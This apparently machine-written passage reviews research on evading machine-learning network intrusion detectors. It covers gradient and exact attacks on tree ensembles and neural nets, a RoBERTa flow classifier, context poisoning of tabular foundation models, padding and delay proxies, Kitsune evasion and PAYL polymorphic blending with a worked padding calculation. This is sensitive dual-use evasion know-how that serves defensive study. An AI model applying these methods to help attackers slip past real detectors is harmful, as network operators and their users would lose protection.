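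But the copy contains every threshold. *Treant* (2019) explains that the trees divide the input space into a finite number of regions, and every input in a region gets the same prediction. The attacker can list the paths that end in a benign leaf and choose the nearest one. Here, one path requires only raising the average size from 90 to 120 bytes, while the other requires both slowing to 50 packets per second and cutting the connection to 300 seconds.

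Most tree-based detectors combine many trees. A random forest averages the predictions of trees trained on different samples of the data, while XGBoost builds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the previous ones. A change to the input that moves one tree towards "benign" may move another towards "malicious". *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proves that finding an evasive input for such a combination is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

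They also show how to solve the problem exactly by translating it into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem for optimisation software. The program has a yes/no variable for each threshold and another variable for each leaf. Its constraints keep these variables consistent: a packet size below 90 must also be below 120, each tree must end in exactly one leaf, and that leaf must match the thresholds on the path to it. Another constraint requires the values of the chosen leaves to add up to a "benign" classification. The software then looks for the solution closest to the original flow. The attacker can also add constraints about traffic, such as requiring every flow to have exactly one protocol.

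An exact search can also prove that no evasive input exists within given limits, which PGD can't do. However, *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) reports that this can take up to an hour for a single example. The attack in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) instead moves step by step between neighbouring combinations of leaves, but it can't prove that no evasive input exists.

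Kantchelian and colleagues tested their method on images of handwritten 2s and 6s. Of the seven models they compared, the random forest and the boosted trees were the easiest to evade, although both had error rates of 0.25% or less. The attacker in that test could change any pixel, which is much more freedom than an attacker who sends traffic has.

### Keeping the altered flow possible

Researchers usually build the rules of traffic into these attacks with a mask and a projection. The mask m is a list with a 1 for each feature the attacker can change and a 0 for each one they can't:

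x′ = Π( x + m · δ )

In the flood example, the mask was (0, 1), which raised the necessary change from 0.14 to 0.35. The projection then corrects any values that are still invalid, for example by rounding 10.4 packets to 10. These corrections can raise the score again, so PGD applies them after every step instead of once at the end.

Some papers limit only the size of the change. This doesn't guarantee that the traffic stays valid, since a change of 0.01 is enough to send a packet to the wrong port. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) nevertheless states that such a cap maintains the traffic's "semantic validity".

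*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) shows how hard it is to keep altered flows valid. Its mask let the attacker change 42 of the 82 flow features, mostly the sizes, counts and timings of the attacker's own packets, but not the server's replies, the TCP flags or the protocol fields. The projection rounded whole-number features, kept every value within the range in the training data, and put each minimum, mean and maximum in the right order. Even so, 74% to 93% of the altered flows broke some arithmetic rule, such as the rule that bytes per second equal total bytes divided by duration.

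Zaro then repeated most of the attacks, recalculating these dependent features after every step, and detection rates barely changed. In the strongest attack on one neural network, detection was 20.7% with the recalculation and 18.7% without it. Grini and colleagues' filter had reduced the effect of attacks far more, but Zaro's attack searched for consistent flows from the start and still found many that evaded detection.

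Another approach starts from a real benign flow. Alatwi and Morisset describe FlowMerge, which combines the features of a malicious flow with those of a flow from the class the attacker wants, by averaging or adding them. FlowMerge always succeeded against one convolutional network, but its designers assumed the attacker knew everything about the classifier and its features.

### Neural networks and trees under the same attack

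Zaro's main experiment is among the most careful recent measurements. It used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, the predecessor of the 2018 dataset, and four detectors: a random forest, XGBoost, a small convolutional network, and a transformer designed for tables. Zaro set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless flows and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. All four detectors caught at least 99.9% of the unaltered attacks.

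The caps apply to features on a logarithmic scale. At ε = 0.2 a typical feature can roughly double, and at ε = 0.5 it can grow fivefold. The table gives the share of malicious flows that each detector still caught when the attacker used the model itself.

| Detector | Attack | Detected at ε = 0.2 | Detected at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | PGD, 10 steps | 97.0% | 22.0% |
| Transformer | PGD, 10 steps | 98.7% | 82.4% |
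| Random forest | Exact search | At least 99.8% | At least 98.8% |
| XGBoost | Exact search | 100.0% | At least 99.3% |

Random changes of the same size had little effect, and the convolutional network still caught 96.7% of flows at ε = 0.5. The damage therefore came from knowing which way to move each feature. An attack that only queried the model's scores reduced detection to 18.7% for the convolutional network and 66.7% for the transformer, so PGD had not found the worst case.

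The results for the trees are stronger evidence because the exact search rules out every allowed change, not only those a particular attack tried. But the results hold only within the caps, which are far too small to cover the slow port scan.

The repaired vectors obey eight arithmetic rules, but Zaro didn't build any packets from them. Some features in the mask, such as total bytes per second, also depend on how the victim's server responds. Nobody knows how many of these flows an attacker could send.

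Resistance to altered attacks was also a poor predictor of how well a model detected new ones. The transformer caught at least 94.6% of altered known attacks at caps up to 0.2, but when Zaro left out one family of attacks at a time during training, it caught an average of only 22.8% of flows from the missing family. The random forest caught 76.2% of flows from missing families.

### A language model against XGBoost

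Atif and Ali's September 2026 comparison tested whether a language model is harder to evade. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model far smaller than those behind current chatbots, to classify flows written as text, with each feature's name next to its value. XGBoost received the same features as plain numbers.

Their attack doesn't use the model at all. It moves each malicious flow part of the way towards μ, the average benign flow in the training data:

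x′ = Π( (1 − ε)x + εμ )

At ε = 0.2, the flow has moved a fifth of the distance. The projection prevents negative values, rounds packet and byte counts, and keeps retransmitted bytes below total bytes. The attack can change 23 of the 29 features but does not change fields such as the protocol. Atif and Ali tested 15,000 altered attacks and 15,000 unaltered benign flows from UNSW-NB15.

| ε | XGBoost F1 | RoBERTa F1 |
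|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| 0.1 | 0.970 | 0.980 |
| 0.2 | 0.619 | 0.968 |
| 0.4 | 0.820 | 0.888 |
| 0.5 | 0.772 | 0.945 |
| 0.7 | 0.655 | 0.925 |

At ε = 0.2, XGBoost caught 45% of the attacks, while RoBERTa caught about 94%. Both kept their false-positive rates below 1%, so RoBERTa wasn't flagging everything. XGBoost did better at ε = 0.4 than at 0.2, even though the flows at 0.4 were closer to normal. Atif and Ali suggest that flows cross the thresholds of different trees in different directions as they move, but they didn't verify this.

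The comparison provides little evidence about an attacker with a copy of RoBERTa, because it didn't test attacks that target the model's particular weaknesses instead of moving every flow towards the same average. The RoBERTa results also come from a single training run. RoBERTa's speed may matter more in practice, because XGBoost processed flows about 5,800 times faster.

Atif and Ali acknowledge that the altered flows may not correspond to traffic anyone could send. They conclude that their results are an upper bound on robustness, but impossible flows would make a detector look weaker than it is. A stronger attack would lower the measured robustness, so the results aren't a lower bound either.

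### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a network trained in advance on many tables. To use one as an intrusion detector, an operator gives it labelled flows, called the context, and the model uses these to classify new flows without further training. Nassiri and colleagues tested two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, alongside XGBoost in a November 2026 study. Each model received 2,000 labelled flows from either CIC-IDS2017 or N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from infected household devices.

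Attackers can also poison the context. Nassiri and colleagues put an artificial pattern into 10 of the 2,000 context rows and labelled those rows benign. On CIC-IDS2017, TabPFN-2.5 then misclassified 95.9% of malicious flows carrying the pattern as benign, and TabICL misclassified 99.7%. The pattern used extreme values that real traffic might not allow. Still, anyone who shares such a detector has to share its context, and recipients need to trust every row.

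To compute evasive inputs, Nassiri and colleagues used 50 steps of PGD, taking gradients from a stand-in network that imitated each model's outputs rather than from the model itself. They also measured how often random noise of the same size changed a prediction, and credited the attack only with the difference. On CIC-IDS2017 at ε = 0.05, the attack changed TabICL's predictions 35 percentage points more often than noise did. At ε = 0.5 the difference was less than 1 point, because noise alone changed nearly as many predictions. On N-BaIoT the attack still changed far more predictions than noise did, with the largest difference, 54 points, for TabPFN-2.5.

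The attack did not have to keep traffic valid, so many of the altered flows may be impossible on a real network. The measure also counts any changed prediction, not only malicious flows misclassified as benign.

All three studies tested XGBoost, with very different results:

| Study | Features the attack could change | Result for XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Zaro | 42 of 82, excluding server replies and flags | Caught at least 99.3% |
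| Atif and Ali | 23 of 29, excluding fields such as the protocol | Recall fell to 45% |
| Nassiri and colleagues | All 75 on CIC-IDS2017 | Up to 38.5 points more changed predictions than noise |

The studies differ in their data, attacks and caps, so the mask may not be the whole explanation. But that explanation fits Zaro's untested guess that the trees rely heavily on features the attacker wasn't allowed to change.

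If so, the trees' robustness may partly reflect the dataset. Before training, Nassiri and colleagues removed seven features from CIC-IDS2017 because each alone could classify more than 97% of flows correctly, which suggested a shortcut. Four of the seven describe the sizes of the server's packets. Zaro dropped addresses, ports and timestamps but kept these features, which the attacker couldn't change. A detector that relies on such a shortcut would be very hard to evade in Zaro's test but might work much less well on a real network.

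## From altered numbers to working traffic

The attacks on known models all end with a feature vector. The attacker then has to find packets that produce it, send them across a network, and still have a working attack when they arrive. A copy of the detector helps the attacker calculate the vector but not deliver the packets, so its value depends on how much of the evasion still works after transmission.

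### Why feature extraction doesn't run backwards

A flow record might list three packets totaling 1,200 bytes, sent over two seconds. Three packets of 400 bytes fit this record, and so do packets of 100, 100 and 1,000 bytes. If every packet has at least 40 bytes, there are 584,821 ways to divide the total, and the middle packet can be sent at any time between the other two. Most of these sequences don't carry the attack. If the record also lists a largest packet of 300 bytes, no sequence fits, because three packets could then total at most 900 bytes.

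The gradient doesn't help with this step either. Han, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* that feature extraction from traffic is neither invertible nor differentiable. If a detector counts packets in two-second windows, delaying a packet from 1.2 to 1.3 seconds changes neither window's count, while delaying one from 1.99 to 2.01 seconds changes both. An attacker can learn from a copy of the model that a lower count would help, but not which packet to delay.

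One way round the problem is to use features that can be converted back into packets. PANDA, an attack by Swain and colleagues, writes each packet's addresses, ports, length and arrival gap as 235 binary digits, and stacks 235 packets into a square image. The attacker applies FGSM to the digits that encode timing, then decodes the image into packets. When Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, saved the altered traffic as an ordinary packet file and read it back in, the anomaly scores returned almost to their original values. Timestamps in the file had to be whole microseconds and couldn't go backwards, which undid part of the change. FGSM can also leave a binary digit at a value like 0.5, which no packet can store.

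The attacker can instead change some packets, run the extractor on them, and check whether the features moved in the intended direction. This works with any extractor the attacker can run or imitate, but it takes many attempts, and the attacker first has to decide which changes to try.

### What an attacker can change, and what it costs

*Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) lists three flow features that an outside attacker controls directly: duration, packets sent and bytes sent. Others, such as packets per second, are calculated from these.

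| Change | Features it moves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Padding packets | More bytes sent, larger average packet | Bandwidth, and the receiver has to ignore the padding |
| Delaying packets | Longer duration and gaps, lower rates | A slower attack, and connections that may time out |
| Splitting content over more packets | More packets, smaller average packet | Extra headers, and more packets that can get lost |
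| Splitting an attack over more connections | Fewer packets and bytes in each flow, but more flows | Time to set up each connection, and a count of connections may give it away |
| Adding harmless packets | More packets and bytes, different gaps | Bandwidth, and the target must not react to them |
| Relaying through a proxy | Sizes and timings, in both directions if the attacker controls both ends | A machine or program to maintain, added delay, and one more thing that can fail |

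Most of these changes only add something. *NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) allows only padding and delay, because shrinking a packet's content can change how the connection behaves, and a relay can't forward a packet before it arrives. An attacker who writes the sending program can also send some packets early. Debicha and colleagues also let the attacker withhold packets or compress their content. Withholding packets is realistic only if the attack doesn't need them, and compression only if the receiver can unpack the content.

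Delay and padding also hinder some attacks more than others. Delay weakens a flood far more than a scan. Malicious software that reports to its controller once an hour can probably add some padding without much trouble, but someone copying a large database out of a company may notice a higher bandwidth bill.

### A proxy for encrypted command traffic

Command-and-control traffic consists of the messages between an infected machine and the server that gives it orders. Most of it is now easy to encrypt, so detectors have to rely on sizes, counts and timings. In *Flow-based detection and proxy-based evasion of encrypted malware C2 traffic*, Novo and Morla (2020) made an early attempt to measure how much less effective evasion becomes when the attacker has to change real packets instead of the feature vector. They assumed that attackers would rather not rewrite complicated malware, so their attack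 uses a small proxy that runs beside the malware and changes the traffic without changing the messages.

The data came from 508 recordings of real malware made between 2016 and 2019, in which a certificate blacklist was used to label 7,672 encrypted flows as command traffic. The detector was a neural network with 86 features. The attacker had the model itself and used a single FGSM step to choose a target. To reach it, the proxy only had to make the flow last longer, which it did by delaying the packets that close the connection.

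| What the attack could change | Malicious flows missed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7% |
| All 86 features, up or down | 95.0% |
| Duration only, up or down | 58.8% |
| Duration only, upwards | 35.5% |
| Duration only, upwards, written into the packets | 26.1% |

Most of the fall comes from the limits on what the proxy can do. Writing the change into packets accounted for another 9.4 percentage points. Novo and Morla think this happened because shifting the last four packets also altered other features, probably the round-trip times. These are the kind of side effects Pierazzi and colleagues describe, and here they worked against the attacker.

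Even 26.1% is almost ten times the original miss rate. But Novo and Morla edited timestamps in recorded files and didn't run the malicious software with a proxy. The software would probably keep working, since the exchange is over by the time the delay begins, but software that reconnects often may reach its server less frequently.

The detector was also far from ready for use. It flagged 7.3% of normal flows, or about 73,000 false alerts for every million. An operator would have to raise the threshold considerably, which would let more of the crafted flows through.

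Novo and Morla compared this attack with a much cruder one, multiplying every malicious flow's duration by a fixed number. Doubling the duration had little effect, with 4.9% of flows missed, but multiplying it by five raised that to 57.9%, and by a hundred to 91.9%. These figures come from edited features, not packets, and the FGSM attack had a cap on its changes that the multiplication didn't. Still, an attacker willing to wait could evade detection more often without the model than the capped attack did with it. Without the model, though, they wouldn't know how much to lengthen the flows.

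Command traffic also differs from a scan in that the attacker owns the server and can change its replies. When Novo and Morla let the attack increase only the server's half of a larger set of features, the detector missed 86.1% of flows, about as many as when both halves could change. They didn't turn this version of the attack into actual packets. But Zaro's tree-based detectors did well in a test where the attacker couldn't change the server's replies, and that restriction wouldn't apply to command traffic.

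### Searching for traffic that evades Kitsune

Kitsune is a detector that scores each packet with a group of small autoencoders. Its features are running statistics of packet sizes, counts and timings, so altering one packet changes the features of later packets. *Kitsune* (2018), the paper that introduced the detector, warned about adversarial attacks and suggested running a signature-based detector alongside it.

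Han and colleagues attacked Kitsune without access to its model or its decisions. Their attacker collects some benign traffic and may know the features, which developers often publish. The attack begins by training two neural networks against each other. One proposes feature vectors close to the malicious ones, and the other tries to tell these proposals from benign vectors. This produces targets that look benign but shouldn't need large changes to the traffic. In a separate test, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between how far a vector had to move and the time and added packets this required, though they counted only cases where the traffic came close to its target.

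A second program then searches for packets whose features come close to these targets. It keeps several altered versions of the attack's traffic, each with different delays and added packets. In every round, it computes each version's features and moves all the versions partly towards the best ones found so far. It never deletes or reorders the attack's own packets. Any packet it adds must be one that the detector counts but the victim's machine ignores.

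To check that the attacks still worked, Han and colleagues rebuilt the test networks with virtual machines and replayed the original and altered traffic. The table gives the share of malicious packets that Kitsune flagged before the alteration but not after. In these runs, the altered attack could take up to five times as long as the original and use up to 50% more packets.

| Attack | Features known | Features unknown | Result of the replay |
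|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet scan for devices | 99.4% | 83.5% | Same 8 devices found, in 2.4 seconds instead of 0.8 |
| Fuzzing (malformed inputs) | 98.7% | 82.7% | Same number of malformed packets |
| Port scan | 97.7% | 35.6% | Same 3 open ports, in 27 seconds instead of 7 |
| Flood using a device-discovery protocol | 78.5% | 53.2% | 39% less bandwidth |
| Password guessing | 71.8% | 49.5% | Same 60 guesses, in 11 seconds instead of 3 |
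| Distributed flood | 55.9% | 33.1% | 36% less bandwidth |

This is better evidence than any feature-space test because actual packets crossed a network. But Han and colleagues didn't know the original targets in detail, so they couldn't tell whether the fuzzing would have broken anything or whether the weaker floods would still have taken a server down. They conclude that the altered traffic keeps its malicious function, but for the floods, that depends on how much bandwidth the attacker needed.

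The percentages are also shares of packets, and an analyst needs only one good alert to spot the attack. Kitsune had flagged about 7,400 of the botnet's packets. If 99.4% of these evade detection, some 40 still raise an alert. Whether anyone notices them depends on how many false alarms surround them. In the password-guessing case, Kitsune still flagged more than a quarter of the packets it had originally caught.

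The choice of features mattered at least as much as the choice of model. When Han and colleagues gave Kitsune's autoencoders flow features from CICFlowMeter instead of Kitsune's own packet features, the botnet's evasion rate fell from 99.4% to 38.9%, even though the attacker knew which features the detector used. They tested six models against two attacks, and flow features lowered the evasion rate in nine of the twelve cases. In one of the other three, which used a support vector machine, the rate rose from 40.3% to 84.6%.

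Han and colleagues also compared their method with an older attack that reads the detector's scores while it searches, and their method got more traffic past the detector in every case. Seeing the scores gives an attacker more information, so the older attack must have used it badly. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much a copy of the model would help an attacker who searches well.

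### The 2026 study of connected devices

In a March 2026 study of networks of connected devices such as cameras and sensors, Debicha and colleagues tested four detectors: a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost, and a nearest-neighbour model, which gives a flow the label of the most similar training flows. The data came from ToN-IoT and BoT-IoT, two datasets of staged traffic.

The attacker has no access to the detector and sends it no queries. Instead, the attacker trains a surrogate model (a stand-in for the detector) and moves each malicious flow's duration, packets sent and bytes sent towards the benign average. The attacker tries small changes to every combination of these three features, then larger ones, and stops when the surrogate classifies the flow as benign. If the real detector makes similar mistakes, it will miss the flow too.

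Before the attack, every detector scored above 90%. Afterwards, average detection was 49% for the nearest-neighbour model, 52% for the decision tree, 53% for the random forest and 64% for XGBoost. Detection varied widely between attack types. XGBoost's detection of distributed floods fell from 100% to 14% on BoT-IoT and from 96% to 38% on ToN-IoT.

Debicha and colleagues call the attacker black-box, but they trained the surrogate on one half of each dataset and the detector on the other. Both models used the same features, and their training data came from the same staged networks. An outsider who scanned a company's network remotely and built an imitation of it would have a less closely matched surrogate and would probably succeed less often.

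The changes were small. On ToN-IoT, the average change in duration was between 0.10 and 1.05 seconds, and a large share of flows evaded detection at the first step. But Novo and Morla found that doubling a flow's duration hardly helped it evade detection. One possible explanation is that the device detectors had learned the exact durations of staged attacks, a shortcut that any small delay would break, but Debicha and colleagues didn't test this.

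The device study also reports no test of whether the attacks still worked. Its program moves impossible feature values back into an allowed range and treats related features consistently, but the study doesn't describe building or replaying any packets. Moving towards the benign average can mean a shorter flow with fewer packets, which an attacker can't always produce. Novo and Morla's attack lost much of its success when shorter flows were ruled out, and lost more when the packets were written. The device study may have a similar gap between its altered numbers and real traffic, and its 2026 date doesn't make it stronger evidence on this point than the 2020 replay experiment.

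### Changing packets without seeing the next one

Han and colleagues' program reads a whole recording before it changes anything, but an attacker during a live connection doesn't know what the other side will send next. Newer work measures how much this difference matters.

Wu and colleagues' October 2026 study concerns classifiers that a censor uses to recognise blocked applications from the first 30 packets of an encrypted connection. The task is much the same as evading an intrusion detector, since the user wants the traffic to pass as something else while the application keeps working. Software at both ends of a tunnel pads and delays packets without changing their order or number. Wu and colleagues tested one version that has all the early packets available before it acts and another that has to choose its changes packet by packet. They counted an attempt as successful only if the classifier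 took the traffic for one particular allowed application.

| Dataset | All early packets known in advance | Packet by packet |
|---|---|---|
| VANT | 82.0% | 33.2% |
| UTMobileNet | 81.8% | 5.6% |

If intrusion detectors behave similarly, success rates from complete recordings overstate what an attacker could do in a live session. The difference should be smaller for scans and floods, where the attacker scripts the traffic and the replies hardly matter, and larger for someone typing commands on a hacked server. Novo and Morla's proxy avoids the problem because it changes only the end of the flow, after everything else has happened. Evading detection is also easier than imitating one chosen application, so the 5.6% may understate how often an attacker would succeed.

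Other recent attacks use a program that builds the altered flow step by step and tries to keep the attack working while evading the detector. *PLAA* (2026) trains a program to choose one packet at a time within limits on rate, content length and flags. It rewards the program for evading the detector and penalizes it if the traffic's rate drifts too far from the original. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) takes a similar approach, using a model of benign traffic to suggest changes and penalizing those that make the attack less effective. It reports an average success rate of 96.65% over 80 scenarios and six detectors, with at most ten changes to each flow. That is much higher than the older results, but the attacker can see whether the detector accepts or rejects the traffic.

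A penalty is weaker than a replay because traffic can keep its rate and still fail as an attack, for instance if padding corrupts a password guess. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) gives an example from the network inside a car. Some of the attacks it tested changed the malicious signal so much that the packet resembled a harmless one. The detector passed the packet, but the attack no longer had its intended effect.

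The attack in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* needs neither feedback nor a surrogate. The attacker shifts packets in time just far enough to cross a window boundary, which changes the statistics the detector computes for both windows. The researchers moved individual packets in recorded traffic and recomputed every feature. With shifts of up to one second, a neural network missed 96.3% of the windows it had previously caught from a distributed attack that slowly exhausted a server's connections. Part of this effect came from windows that the shift left empty, which produce no record. On the other dataset, the effect on floods, scans and password guessing was close to zero. Larger shifts also made the traffic easier to detect with a monitor that compares expected and actual packet times.

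### What a real network does to a crafted flow

Even a flow that evades the detector in the laboratory may look different by the time it reaches the real one, because network delays vary from packet to packet. This variation is called jitter. A packet meant to arrive one millisecond after a window boundary lands in the wrong window if the network delivers it three milliseconds early. According to Wu and colleagues, an earlier tool that uses formal constraints to solve for valid traffic often finds no solution under realistic jitter. An attacker can allow for jitter by making larger changes than the calculation requires, but larger delays slow the attack further.

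Lost packets cause a different problem. The seven-packet flow evaded the earlier toy detector with a score of about −0.3. If one of its packets is lost after passing the detector and the sender repeats it, the detector counts eight packets and about 5,714 bytes. The mean stays the same, but the score rises to exactly zero. A second lost packet raises it to about 0.3, and the detector issues an alert. Padding can cause such losses. In Wu and colleagues' load tests on a simulated network, no packets were lost until the altered traffic exceeded the link's capacity, after which losses grew.

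Other people's traffic can interfere too. If a feature counts all packets sent to one server, everyone using that server affects the count, so the attacker can't predict it. Han and colleagues note that Kitsune has no features based on the destination alone, so this didn't limit their attack.

A mismatch between the attacker's feature extractor and the detector's probably reduces evasion more than any of these. In the Kitsune experiments, average evasion across the six attacks fell from about 84% when the attacker knew all the features to 56% when they knew none and had to use common substitutes. For the port scan, it fell by almost two thirds. Even two versions of NetFlow can divide the same packets differently, so a flow crafted for one version may become two flows in the other, with quite different numbers.

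An attacker who obtains a shared model may not face this last obstacle, because the feature code can come with it, as in Preuveneers and Joosen's template. The attacker can then test changes on their own machine under simulated jitter and packet loss, and keep only those that evade detection in, say, 95 of 100 trials. They would still have to guess how much delay and loss the victim's network adds.

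## Imitating normal traffic, and detectors that keep a secret key

In 2004, Ke Wang and Salvatore Stolfo of Columbia University introduced an anomaly detector called PAYL. By 2006, some researchers were proposing that defenders exchange learned detectors such as PAYL, while others were working out how to evade it. An attacker can evade an anomaly detector by making an attack resemble normal traffic, which researchers call mimicry. A published PAYL model describes the traffic the attacker has to imitate. Researchers later tried to avoid this problem with an idea from cryptography, publishing the method but keeping a key secret.

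### How PAYL scores a packet

PAYL analyzes packet contents, not flow records. For each of the 256 possible byte values, it stores the byte's average share of a normal packet and how much that share varies between packets. It keeps a separate profile of these values for each port and packet length. Normal web requests consist mostly of printable characters, while attack code contains many unprintable bytes, so the two have very different profiles.

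Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, give the anomaly score in essentially this form:

score = Σ |f̂(x) − f(x)| / (σ(x) + α)

Here f(x) is the average share of byte x in normal packets, f̂(x) is its share in the packet under test, and σ(x) is the standard deviation of its share across normal packets. The small constant α prevents division by zero.

In a simplified example, traffic has only three symbols. Normal packets are 50% a, 30% b and 20% c, and σ + α is 0.1 for each symbol. An attack packet with 2 a, 2 b and 6 c has shares of 20%, 20% and 60%. These differ from the normal shares by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, so the score is 8. With a threshold of 3, PAYL flags the packet. The order of the symbols doesn't affect the score. A second version of PAYL counts pairs of neighbouring bytes, which captures some of the order.

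### The proposal to exchange models

In *Intrusion and Anomaly Detection Model Exchange for Mobile Ad-Hoc Networks* (2006), Cretu, Parekh and colleagues proposed that devices send each other their PAYL models. In a mobile ad hoc network, handheld devices connect directly by radio, often without checking who is joining. Building a model takes traffic and battery power that many of these devices lack. The researchers suggested that a device get its model from an office computer before deployment, from a stronger device that listens to the surrounding traffic, or from a visitor whose own network already had one. A compressed model was only about 50 kilobytes.

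A device merges two models by averaging them. If a byte makes up 50% of normal content in one model and 60% in the other, the merged value is 55%. If only one model has a profile for some packet length, the merged model includes that profile unchanged.

Devices could also compare models to decide which other devices to trust, assuming that a device with a very different model probably sends very different traffic. Cretu and colleagues tried this on four models, using a distance that runs from 0 to 2. When they compared the bytes in packets, two machines with the same users were 0.59 apart, a machine with more media traffic was 0.74 from one of them, and a model built mostly from attacks was 1.64 away. When they compared packet lengths, the media machine was 1.52 away, not far from the attack model's 1.90. A check based on lengths could therefore have rejected a harmless device.

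The evidence for merging is also weak. On three of four test recordings, the model merged from the two similar machines raised about as many alerts as the first machine's model alone. On the fourth, it raised 2,187, while the two original models raised 11,201 and 3,394. Cretu and colleagues concluded that merging was reliable, but they didn't report which alerts were real, so the drop could reflect fewer false alarms or more missed attacks.

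Cretu and colleagues saw no need to encrypt the models, which contain only statistics and so wouldn't reveal sensitive content. This argument addresses the privacy of the users whose traffic went into the model, but not what the model reveals about the detector. They left mimicry and gradual corruption of the merged model by attackers for later work, although they expected the short contacts in such networks to prevent the corruption.

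Cretu and colleagues' trust check has a similar gap. A hostile device could record another device's model and present it as its own, and the copy would match perfectly. The researchers wanted devices to keep checking whether a newcomer's traffic fitted the model it had announced, so the attacker would also have to make its attacks fit the copied model.

### Making an attack match the profile

Fogla and colleagues showed how an attacker can imitate normal traffic. Their attacker controls a machine that normally communicates with the target and knows that the target's network uses PAYL, but has neither the model nor the exact threshold. The attacker records normal packets on their way to the target, then uses PAYL's own training method to approximate its profile of normal traffic.

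Next, the attacker uses a substitution table to replace each byte of the attack code with one that is common in normal traffic, then adds padding until the byte frequencies match those of normal traffic. A small decoder in the packets removes the padding and restores the code on the victim's machine. The decoder and the table add bytes, so the attacker has to allow for them when choosing the other bytes.

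Suppose the attack has length L. The amount of padding depends on the most overused symbol, which the attacker finds by dividing each symbol's share in the attack by its normal share. The largest ratio is δ:

δ = max f̂(x) / f(x)

The final packet must have length δL, because padding can dilute an overused symbol but can't remove it. The attacker then adds L × (δf(x) − f̂(x)) copies of each symbol x. For the three-symbol attack, the calculation looks like this:

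| Symbol | Normal share | Count in attack | Ratio | Padding | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 2 | 0.4 | 13 | 15 |
| b | 30% | 2 | 0.67 | 7 | 9 |
| c | 20% | 6 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

The largest ratio is 3, so the 10 original symbols grow to 30, of which 20 are padding. The shares are now exactly 50%, 30% and 20%, and the anomaly score falls from 8 to 0.

Substitution lets the attacker do this with much less padding. If the attacker first writes a for every c, b for every a and c for every b, the attack has 6 a's, 2 b's and 2 c's. Adding two b's makes the packet 50% a, 33% b and 17% c. The score is about 0.7, well below the threshold, and the packet has 12 symbols instead of 30. The attacker still has to send the table that reverses the substitution, which takes up some of the space saved.

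Fogla and colleagues tested the method on 15 days of web traffic to their department at Georgia Tech. They trained PAYL on 14 of the days and let the attacker learn from the remaining one. The 558-byte attack code exploited an old flaw in Windows Media Services. They spread it over several packets to leave more room for padding in each, and counted the attack as successful only if every packet evaded detection.

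Estimating the profile took little data. The estimate settled after 8 to 14 packets for single bytes and 18 to 40 for byte pairs, depending on packet length. The next table shows how many packets the attacker then needed to evade the single-byte version of the detector when each packet had its own substitution table.

| Normal packets PAYL wrongly flags | 418-byte packets | 730-byte packets | 1,460-byte packets |
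|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 5 | 3 |
| 1% | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Even an operator who accepted false alarms on a tenth of normal packets, far too many for any real network, would have missed an attack of five medium-sized packets. But even at much higher thresholds, PAYL could detect every attack from CLET, an older tool that adds padding but doesn't substitute bytes.

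Counting pairs of bytes helped the detector only slightly. Finding a perfect substitution for pairs is NP-complete, but a quick approximate method was good enough for the attacker. Attack packets scored higher, but normal packets also varied more, so the operator had to raise the threshold.

These results are convincing about detection but are weaker evidence that the attack still worked, because Fogla and colleagues measured anomaly scores and didn't describe an attack on a live server. The attacker's sample also came from the same department as PAYL's training data. Someone who saw only one machine's conversations with the target might have needed more packets.

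### What a published profile would add

An attacker who has the real profile doesn't need to estimate it. This saves little work for someone who can already watch the target's traffic, because a few dozen packets are enough for an estimate. Radio networks like the one Cretu and colleagues had in mind are probably the clearest case, since anyone close enough to overhear an unencrypted model may also overhear the traffic it was built from.

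The profile is much more valuable to an outsider. To estimate it, Fogla and colleagues' attacker had to break into a machine that communicates with the target, or send the target's service ordinary requests and hope that they resembled everyone else's. With a published profile, the attacker can prepare everything in advance and avoids the error in the estimate. In the experiments, the blended packets scored higher against PAYL's real profile than against the attacker's estimate, so an attacker working from an estimate has to leave a margin below the detection threshold. Someone with the real profile and the threshold can calculate exactly how much padding is enough.

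Whether one organisation's profile helps an attacker against another depends on how similar their traffic is. Cretu and colleagues found that two machines with the same users had much more similar models than machines with different kinds of traffic, which suggests that a profile's usefulness varies. But their scheme merges the models that are already similar, and averaging makes them more so. A profile leaked by one device would then describe fairly well what the other devices in the merge accept.

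### Anagram and its secret mask

Three of the four people behind the exchange proposal took up the mimicry problem the same year. Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, in *Anagram*, admit that they, like most researchers, had suspected that mimicry would defeat PAYL. Their new detector records which short sequences of bytes occur in normal traffic, without counting them. With sequences of five bytes, the text "GET /in" contains "GET /", "ET /i" and "T /in". The anomaly score is

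score = (sequences never seen in training) / (all sequences in the packet)

Anagram stores the known sequences in a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a sequence, it uses several hash functions, each of which scrambles the sequence into a number that gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check a new sequence, it computes the positions the same way and tests whether all those bits are 1. The check never misses a stored sequence but occasionally accepts one that was never stored. Anagram also has a second filter with sequences from known attacks, and a new sequence that matches it counts five times.

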